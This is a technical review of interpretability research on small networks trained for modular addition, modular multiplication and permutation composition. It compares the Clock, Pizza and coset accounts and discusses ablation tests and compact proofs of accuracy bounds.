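Attention can multiply because the weights it gives to a and b depend on the inputs. If the weights are constant, it can only add. To study the change from one method to the other, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention using a setting called the attention rate, which runs from 0 (constant) to 1 (ordinary).

In one-layer transformers of width 128, raising the attention rate moved the networks from Pizza to Clock, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate, which the researchers attribute to extra width helping the MLP more than it helps attention. The rate makes one method more likely but doesn't determine it. After several tries at width 1,024 with ordinary attention, the researchers found a network with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza.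 They also suggest that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

This comparison excludes most of the trained networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings circular enough to include. The other embeddings formed lines or looping curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes these shapes to plotting one frequency against another. That explains how the plots look, but not why the networks were excluded, because the circularity test scores each direction separately and gives any pure wave a perfect score.

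### One algorithm for all the networks

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* mainly claims that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same strategy, which McCracken and colleagues call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that share a remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is where the cosets overlap.

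A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a wave can do something similar. At frequency 15, a step of 4 moves the angle by 60/59 of a turn, which is almost a full turn. A neuron that responds strongly to 20 therefore responds almost as strongly to 16 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Their abstract algorithm is:

1. Choose some frequencies at random, with their number growing in proportion to log n, where n is the modulus.
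2. For each frequency, make neurons whose activity is a wave of that frequency.
3. Set the phases so that the neurons pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.

Adding the neurons' outputs then finds the overlap. By the paper's estimate, slightly more than ln n frequencies give the right answer a lead of at least 0.16 per frequency about half the time. For n = 113 that means five, the number of key frequencies in the main Clock network. The derivation relies on rough approximations, but in experiments with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

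For the neurons, the paper proposes a simple form. Before the nonlinear step, each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(w_k(a − s)) + cos(w_k(b − t)),

where s and t are the neuron's two phases. The researchers fitted this form to first-layer neurons, put the fitted waves in place of the real inputs, and measured accuracy. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In a large share of the combinations, all ten kept perfect accuracy. MLPs with up to four layers passed with sums of such waves throughout, while the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

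This is good evidence that the neurons are waves. The theorem about cosets adds less, because it follows almost directly from the definition of an approximate coset. Such a coset may contain any number of steps, so even the full set of numbers qualifies.

The evidence that networks tend to learn exact cosets is mixed. With n = 66, networks learned frequencies that divide n more often than others, and the paper counts this as strong support. With n = 91, every frequency appeared about equally often over 100,000 training runs. The paper counts this as support too, saying it shows why the cosets have to be approximate. A claim that fits both results predicts little about which frequencies a network will learn.

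McCracken and colleagues accept that circuits can differ. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search algorithm, one with a queue and the other with a linked list. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are still different formulas for how a network computes the sum, but they share the plan of combining evidence from several frequencies.

### Degree 1 or degree 2

The simple form has degree 1 because it adds a wave in a to a wave in b without multiplying them. The polynomials in the original Clock analysis include products of such waves and have degree 2. The two descriptions are compatible because McCracken and colleagues fitted the neuron's input, while the Clock analysis fitted its output.

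The nonlinear step can turn a degree-1 input into a degree-2 output. In the Pizza algorithm, the inputs are sums such as cos A + cos B, and taking absolute values produces something close to a multiple of cos(A + B), which has degree 2. A degree-2 fit to a neuron's output therefore doesn't show that the neuron's input contained a product.

The disagreement is about whether attention multiplies the waves or only adds them before they reach the MLP. If attention multiplies them, the neurons' inputs contain degree-2 terms and the network resembles a Clock. Otherwise, the MLP must produce the products, as in the Pizza.

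### Comparing hundreds of networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks are the same even at this level. They group the neurons that share a frequency and study the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs (a, b). This isn't an independent check, because all five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one.

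Under mild conditions, a theorem shows that degree-1 neurons can produce only two shapes. If every neuron has equal phases for a and b, the points fill the Pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the angles A and B separate. The theorem excludes the Clock's circle, but assuming degree-1 neurons already rules out the Clock's products, so evidence about whether networks learn the Clock has to come from trained networks.

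The most direct evidence comes from the networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In their Clock network, two directions captured over 99 per cent of the variance in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. Plotted along those directions, the inputs filled a disc, almost exactly as in the Pizza network. An ideal Clock would also need only two directions, but its inputs would lie on a circle.

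Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active. When the phases are equal, this peak falls where a = b. They compared the types with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and can reach about 1.4 here. They also used it to compare results from Zhong and colleagues' two tests.

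| Types compared | Location of peaks | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and an MLP that adds the embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Constant attention and an MLP that receives them side by side | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |

On all three measures, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than to either MLP. The peaks are in nearly the same place in both, and an analysis of holes in the shapes gave similar results for networks with one to three layers. The researchers conclude that the transformers are very close under every measure, but a difference of 0.775 is more than half the maximum, and they label it "very strong" in their table. They stress that neither of the older tests always separates the two types.

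The location of a neuron's peak also can't show how much of its input is degree 2. An input of cos A + cos B + 10 cos(A + B) is mostly the degree-2 term, but it peaks at a = b = 0, just as cos A + cos B does. The paper acknowledges that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention combine the two kinds of term, and describes attention as a weak nonlinearity.

### When two explanations are the same

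Part of the dispute is about what "the same algorithm" means. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this rule the Clock and the Pizza are different formulas, because a network that multiplies in its attention layer implements only the Clock. The abstract algorithm covers both, so at that level there is only one explanation. Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction because they found that a definition without one leads to absurd results.

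They also offer a way to compare two networks without knowing what either computes. The procedure makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is 1 if each outcome occurs about half the time, as expected when the two networks share an explanation, and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

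Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates, and each had 100 variants. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting programs averaged 0.01 with those that look for duplicates, so the score also reflects how similar two different programs are.

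This experiment didn't include modular addition, where the result would depend on the layer. Two networks are close here if a linear map can turn each one's activations into the other's. No weighted sum of cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B equals cos(A + B), so an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza would look different at the input to the MLP. They would look similar at the logits, where the two formulas overlap so much.

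The same issue affects the comparison of the disc and the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as one family because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. But no linear map turns the disc back into the torus, because the first map loses information about the separate angles. A measure that requires linear maps in both directions would count them as different.

### A measurement that could decide

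In the published Clock network, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency lie almost entirely in a disc, yet when only a single circle is left in the embedding, the network's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b. All nearly opposite pairs fall close to the centre of the disc whatever their answer, so neurons that received only the disc could hardly tell them apart. The information that distinguishes these pairs must come from the 1 per cent of the variance outside the disc or from attention output that bypasses the MLP. A tiny share of the variance may contain what the answer depends on, as in the odd-and-even network.

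A replacement test on this network could settle the question. A researcher would isolate one circle, keep only part of the neurons' inputs, and measure the right answer's lead on nearly opposite pairs. They would also need to test the output that bypasses the MLP in the same way.

| Smallest part that preserves the lead | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The disc | The Pizza, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue |
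| All degree-1 terms | A third method that relies on unequal phases |
| The degree-2 terms | The Clock, at least for these pairs |

McCracken and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced neurons with degree-1 waves, but they measured the accuracy of whole networks. A network that uses several frequencies can rely on the others when a pair is nearly opposite on one circle, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the degree-1 terms were enough at each frequency.

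## Checking the modular-addition formula on every input

With p = 113, there are only 12,769 input pairs, so running a trained network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. This brute-force check doesn't depend on or reveal how the network finds its answers, so it works equally well on a network that nobody understands.

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP's neurons produce cos(A + B), where A and B are again the angles of a and b. Each neuron can only add its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for a simpler network and tried to verify their explanation without running every input.

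### What each neuron contributes

Their network is a one-layer transformer with constant attention and p = 59, the design in which Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm. It has 512 neurons, like the original transformer, but its attention can't multiply. Explaining its MLP therefore doesn't show which parts of the computation the original network does in attention and which it does in the MLP.

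Since attention only averages here, each neuron receives a wave in the half-angle s = (A + B)/2. The wave also has a factor cos((A − B)/2), which is the same for all neurons of one frequency. Leaving that factor aside, neuron i outputs

ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)),

where the phase φᵢ is a fixed shift. The neuron then changes the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(C + ψᵢ), where C is the answer's angle and ψᵢ is a second phase. Yip and colleagues noticed that ψᵢ is almost exactly twice φᵢ. Nothing in the network's design requires this.

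### Rectangles under a curve

Suppose the network had infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle. Adding their contributions would give an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C),

with φ running from −π to π. To see why, write θ for s + φ. The second factor becomes

cos(C − 2s)·cos 2θ − sin(C − 2s)·sin 2θ.

The sin 2θ term integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. The remaining term is cos(C − 2s) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ, which is ⅔. Since 2s = A + B, the result is ⅔ cos(C − A − B), which is the wave the formula needs.

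The doubled phases also explain the absolute value in the Pizza formula. When cos((A − B)/2) is negative, every neuron's input changes sign, which is equivalent to shifting every phase by half a turn. Doubling makes that shift a full turn, so the integral stays the same and only the absolute value of the cosine matters.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each supplies one rectangle. The height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and the width depends on the size of its weights. Estimating an area by adding up rectangles is called numerical integration. It can work with very few of them. Take twelve neurons with phases 30° apart, and let c be the right answer:

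| θ | Height of each rectangle |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.433 |
| 60° and −60° | −0.25 |
| The other seven | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.366. Each rectangle is a twelfth of a full turn wide, or 0.524 radians, so the area is 0.715, about 7 per cent more than ⅔.

### Measured and guaranteed error

Yip and colleagues compared the sum with the integral at the network's four key frequencies, first by trying every input and then by calculating a bound on the error without trying them all. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. Adding up these limits, plus an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, bounds the error for every input and every answer, and requires a single pass through the neurons. The table gives the error from each method as a percentage of the signal's average size.

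| Frequency | Measured error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The measured errors are good evidence for the account. The guarantees are much weaker but still informative, because assuming that the neurons output nothing would give an error of 100 per cent.

These guarantees can't prove that the answers are right. Suppose the four frequencies have equal weight, each wave peaks at 1, and a = b. The right answer then leads the runner-up by 2.1, but errors as large as the guarantees allow could reduce that lead by 2.8. Yip and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no bound on the complete logits. Such a bound would have to include parts they left out, such as the MLP's biases and the path around the MLP.

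The bound is loose partly because it assumes that the errors of neighbouring rectangles never cancel. At frequency 12, the gaps between phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. Phases drawn at random would have gaps about as irregular, although Yip and colleagues call the spacing roughly uniform. With random phases and equal widths, the error would typically be about a quarter of the signal. The trained network's error is much smaller, so its phases and widths must somehow compensate for each other.

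He and colleagues report suggestive evidence from their two-layer networks, where the phases of each frequency group were still nearly balanced around the circle after being multiplied by 2, 3 or 4. Numerical integration needs this balance because its largest errors depend on how well waves in φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ cancel across the neurons. Summing each wave takes one pass through the neurons, and these sums could replace much of the worst-case bound.

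*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with random phases, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as neurons are added to the network. The proof assumes that each neuron has separate random phases for a and b, and an output phase equal to their sum. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) has a similar proof that also covers square waves, so the method doesn't depend on exact cosines. Both proofs are about networks whose weights are set by formula, and don't show what training produces.

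To see how common the pattern is, Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks with new seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and they calculated errors only for those 100. For 295 of the 358 key frequencies in these networks, all the measured errors were below 0.1, compared with an average signal of 0.85. Numerical integration is therefore common in networks of this type, but the 51 omitted networks may work partly in another way.

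### Why a Pizza network can look like a Clock

The Clock formula fitted this network's logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). This seemed to contradict the account, because the Clock formula requires multiplication and constant attention can't multiply.

The explanation comes from splitting ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2. The absolute-value half does the integration described above, and its contribution to the logits fits the Pizza formula almost perfectly. The linear half contributes nothing at a neuron's main frequency, because that integral is zero. But most neurons also receive a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, and the linear half turns it into a multiple of

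−cos(A − B) · cos(A + B − C).

When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, −cos(A − B) is close to 1, so this term strengthens the right answer where the Pizza is weakest. When a and b are close together, the term reduces a signal that is already strong. As a result, the right answer's lead depends much less on a − b, as in the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues had seen these doubled frequencies in the embedding but thought they were not significant, because the three main circles alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a term can even out the margins without changing many answers. Someone who judged the network only by the fit to its final logits would have picked the wrong method.

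The absolute-value half of ReLU may also matter most in other networks. He and colleagues replaced ReLU with various other functions after training, and their networks still worked perfectly with a broad class of them. They conclude that ReLU's essential property is its even part, |x|/2, which has the same value at x and −x.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Yip and colleagues took the idea of checking an explanation by proof from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof uses an explanation to calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy with less work than running the network on every input. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything unexplained, but a wrong explanation tends to make the bound weaker.

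This gives two measures of an explanation: how much computation the proof takes and how tight the bound is. Brute force gives a perfect bound but takes the most computation. The bound "the accuracy is at least zero" takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation should give a tighter bound for the same computation, or the same bound for less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, however researchers found it.

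Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention head and no MLP. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
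| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the simple pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with the number of inputs. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is impossible in practice, but this proof guaranteed an average of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

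The bounds were also tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better, though the relationship was only moderate. Among proofs that treat attention as one simple pattern, networks closer to that pattern had tighter bounds. In the group with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern explained 41 per cent of the variance in the bound.

### How small errors spoil a bound

The third proof still calculates the attention scores in full. It loses accuracy because it assumes the worst case separately for several parts of the calculation, even when no single input produces all of those worst cases. The fourth proof saves computation by keeping only the simple patterns in the scores and bounding the remainder, and this bound greatly weakens its guarantee. In one network, after Gross and colleagues removed the simple patterns, the remaining scores for different numbers differed by at most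 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder can't change which number gets the most attention.

But computing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying four matrices together, which the fourth proof is meant to avoid. Methods that need less computation bound the matrices separately and combine the results. For each bound, the last column gives the difference between two numbers that would outweigh it.

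| Method | Bound on the remainder | Equivalent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Combine the most each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Combine row differences, in linear time | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so the last bound is useless. The errors in the four matrices look like noise and mostly cancel, but the methods that need less computation have to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The guaranteed accuracy for this network was 64 per cent with a method that needed more computation and kept the bound below 8, and 29 per cent with the bound of 97.

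Gross and colleagues suspect that why such noise doesn't build up often has no short explanation. If so, a weak bound may mean only that nobody can prove the noise harmless without a lot of computation. They suggest that estimates for the typical case might replace worst-case guarantees.

### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained a guarantee for the accuracy of a whole network with ReLU neurons, which Yip and colleagues did not have. Their 100 networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, for which there are 14,400 possible pairs.

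Their proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest. It also bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that distance, the real network must be right. A symmetry in the explanation makes the margin the same for every input pair, so one run of the idealised network is enough to calculate it. The Fourier formula for modular addition has the same property, but a similar proof would still need a tight bound on the distance that takes little compute.

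The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, which showed that the explanation had real gaps. An earlier, rival explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the rival explanation, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a proof may do so too pessimistically.

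Writing a proof by hand for each network is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations at many layers into a shared list of features. On a language model with 33 million weights, trained to write children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP layers, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

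## Choosing the wrong basis: modular multiplication and permutation groups

The Fourier formula for modular addition is short because waves in a and b suit the task. These waves form a basis, a set of building blocks that can be combined to produce any list of numbers. Any basis can describe an embedding exactly, but one may need only a few building blocks where another needs all of them. An analyst using an unsuitable basis can therefore miss a short formula. A suitable basis can also mislead, because a short description of the numbers in a network doesn't show how the network computed them.

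### Multiplication seen through the wrong waves

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on modular multiplication, the remainder when a·b is divided by 97. They analysed the embedding with the same sine and cosine waves that had worked for addition. They found all frequencies at about equal strength, rather than a few key ones, with cosines stronger than sines. They concluded that multiplication needs every frequency and did not try to write down a formula.

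In another experiment, Furuta and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, froze everything except the embedding and output weights, and retrained those on multiplication. This sped up learning, whereas reusing only the addition embedding hindered it. They suggested that the two tasks might share an algorithm but not an embedding. That fits a simpler explanation, that multiplication is addition with the numbers relabelled.

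### The discrete logarithm

Take p = 7 and multiply by 3 repeatedly, keeping the remainder each time:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power is 1 again. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, which makes 3 a generator, and the exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and 3³ gives 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

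For any prime p, the multiplication table without zero is the table for addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers in a different order. A network could put the numbers in that order in its embedding and then proceed as for addition:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k·cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/(p − 1)),

where log is the discrete logarithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, published in June 2026, proposes this formula for a one-layer transformer with p = 113, trained with the same settings as the original addition network. The paper compares the additive Fourier transform, which looks for waves in a, with the multiplicative one, which looks for waves in log a.

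| Measure | Waves in a | Waves in log a |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. For each of ten primes from 59 to 113, the trained networks had four to seven key frequencies. At p = 113, about 80 per cent of seeds showed the pattern. The paper calls the pattern universal but does not describe the remaining seeds.

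Number theory explains why the additive transform fails so completely. If an embedding places the numbers around a circle by their discrete logarithms, the additive transform spreads that circle exactly evenly over all its frequencies. (The paper's additive waves repeat every 112 numbers instead of every 113, which is slightly wrong for remainders, but the correct waves would have done no better.)

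The logarithms may also explain the strong cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw. In the table for p = 7, the exponents of a and 7 − a differ by 3, and in general the exponents of a and p − a differ by half of p − 1. A wave in log a with an even frequency therefore has the same value at a and p − a, so it contains only cosines in a. A wave with an odd frequency contains only sines. A network that relied mainly on even frequencies would therefore look biased towards cosines. Reordering the original embeddings by logarithm would show whether their network relied on even frequencies.

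*The Discrete-Log Clock* claims that earlier work, including *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) and work by Furuta and colleagues, missed the pattern by using the additive transform. This criticism doesn't fit *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which reorders the weights of trained networks by discrete logarithm before transforming them. It also gives explicit weights for a two-layer network, and these contain waves in log a. Its solution uses many frequencies in log a, spread over the neurons. The new finding in *The Discrete-Log Clock* is that a transformer can work with about four.

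The evidence for the formula is still weaker than for addition, because *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports no ablation or replacement test. After the reordering, the task is modular addition, so the network could also be using the Pizza method.

The formula's four frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, allow an unusually precise ablation test. The logarithms of c and 113 − c differ by 56, and a shift of 56 leaves any wave with an even frequency unchanged, so only frequency 47 can distinguish these two answers. Removing it from the logits should reduce accuracy to about half, and nearly every mistake should be 113 minus the right answer. A different pattern of mistakes would be evidence against the formula.

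### Permutations as matrices

A permutation rearranges objects, and performing two in a row gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to identify the result of combining two of them, a and b. The result can depend on their order, unlike in addition.

To extend the Clock to this task, they replaced the waves with representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. Five objects have seven irreducible representations, from which one can build all the others. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The proposed formula is

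logit(c) ≈ Σ_ρ α_ρ·tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Nearly all the variation in the embeddings lay in the 17 directions, out of 120 available, that belong to these two representations. Removing the standard part of the product ab from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that guessing gives. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.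 They concluded that the neurons multiply matrices but, as Wu and colleagues point out, did not explain how ReLU neurons would do this.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the permutation's sign, where it is just multiplication by +1 or −1. They noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values.

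A neuron can test whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves that object to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place i to place 5. With the values from an example by Stander and colleagues, the first permutation adds 6 − 2j to the neuron's input and the second adds 2i − 6, for a total of 2(i − j). If i equals j, the object goes from place 1 to place 5 and the total is zero. The neuron fires only if i is larger than j, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires if i is smaller. If either neuron fires, the combined permutation doesn't make this move, and the output weights favour answers that don't make it. There are 25 such moves, and knowing which ones occur identifies the permutation.

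The permutations that make a given move form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group called a subgroup. Here the subgroup is the set of permutations that leave one place alone, but some neurons use other subgroups. For each neuron in 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, Stander and colleagues searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's inputs. For the vast majority of neurons, the variance left within the cosets was less than a millionth of the total. In the median five-object network, they could remove the 42 least concentrated of its 128 neurons without losing accuracy.

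### Why the same ablations fit both accounts

For the standard representation, the two accounts predict the same logits. The trace of a permutation's matrix in this representation equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that c and the correct answer send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these matches would produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues expected from multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general connection between coset counting and traces.

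The neurons' outputs have the same ambiguity. The 16 entries of the standard matrices, together with a constant, contain the same information as the 25 yes-or-no facts about which object goes where, because each set can be written as weighted sums of the other. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard part of ab, they also removed all of those facts, so the loss would have risen sharply under either account. A weighted sum could also recover accurate matrices from a network that only tested which object goes where.

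The small number of input values does distinguish the accounts. An arbitrary weighted sum of matrix entries could take a different value for each of the 120 permutations, and the matrix account doesn't explain why the neurons' inputs take so few values.

Stander and colleagues relied more on a series of interventions. For example, they predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would lower the loss, because the neurons only have to detect whether their total is zero. The loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so those networks can't be using the coset method.

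| Change | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

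### Joining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues combined the two descriptions. They proved that if a neuron's input belongs to a single representation and is constant on cosets, it must come from a small set of vectors that the permutations shuffle among themselves, as rotations shuffle the corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors.

With that set, their formula reduces to a scoring rule. The network assigns a number t to each of the five places. For each object n, let pₙ be the place where the first permutation puts it. Let qₙ be the place from which the second permutation would have to take it for c to be the right answer. Then, up to a positive scale,

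logit(c) = constant − Σₙ max(0, t(qₙ) − t(pₙ)).

The right answer has pₙ = qₙ for every object, so its penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, the differences still add up to zero, because both lists contain every place once. If the five numbers are all different, at least one difference must be positive, so the answer gets a penalty. The network needs 25 neurons, one for each pair of places, and they must all use the same five numbers. Because the differences add up to zero, replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles every penalty, which explains the absolute-value result.

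This rule and the trace formula score wrong answers differently. If c is one swap away from the right answer, the trace always falls from 4 to 2, while the rule's penalty depends on which places the swap involves. With evenly spaced numbers, the trace explains only 53 per cent of the variance in the rule's scores, and no spacing raises this above about 57 per cent. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the trace explained about 79 per cent of the variance that the sign did not explain, so that network probably doesn't follow the simplest version of the rule.

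Many of Wu and colleagues' networks didn't follow it either. In some, different neurons used different numbers for the places, and in others some pairs of places had no neuron. The remaining 55 of the 100 networks had an average guaranteed accuracy of 91.7 per cent. All 100 fitted both older descriptions, which are correct about individual neurons but don't specify how the neurons work together.

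The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. They had expected the size of a representation's matrices to determine whether a network learns it, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also has 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so it needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often the networks learned the representation. This is good evidence for the new account because another group had collected the data before anyone proposed the explanation.

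### Trying more than one basis

Someone who extracts a formula from a network should fit it in at least two bases and report both results. The candidate bases should come from the structure of the task, because an analyst who can reorder the inputs freely can turn almost any list of numbers into a smooth curve. The discrete logarithm leaves little freedom to reorder them. For p = 113 there are 48 possible generators, but changing the generator only renumbers the frequencies without changing the number of peaks. Random orderings and an untrained network are useful controls, since neither should give a sparse result.

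A short formula may exist even when the result is dense in two bases. Furuta and colleagues' networks also learned ab + a + b, which equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. The natural waves for this task are in log(a + 1), and they would look spread over nearly all frequencies in both the additive and the multiplicative transform.

Before running an ablation, the analyst should write down what result to expect under each rival account and which result would count against the chosen one. For the permutation networks, removing the standard representation would ruin performance under both accounts, so that test could not distinguish them. Counting the distinct values in a neuron's inputs could, as could examining the scores of answers one swap away from the right one.
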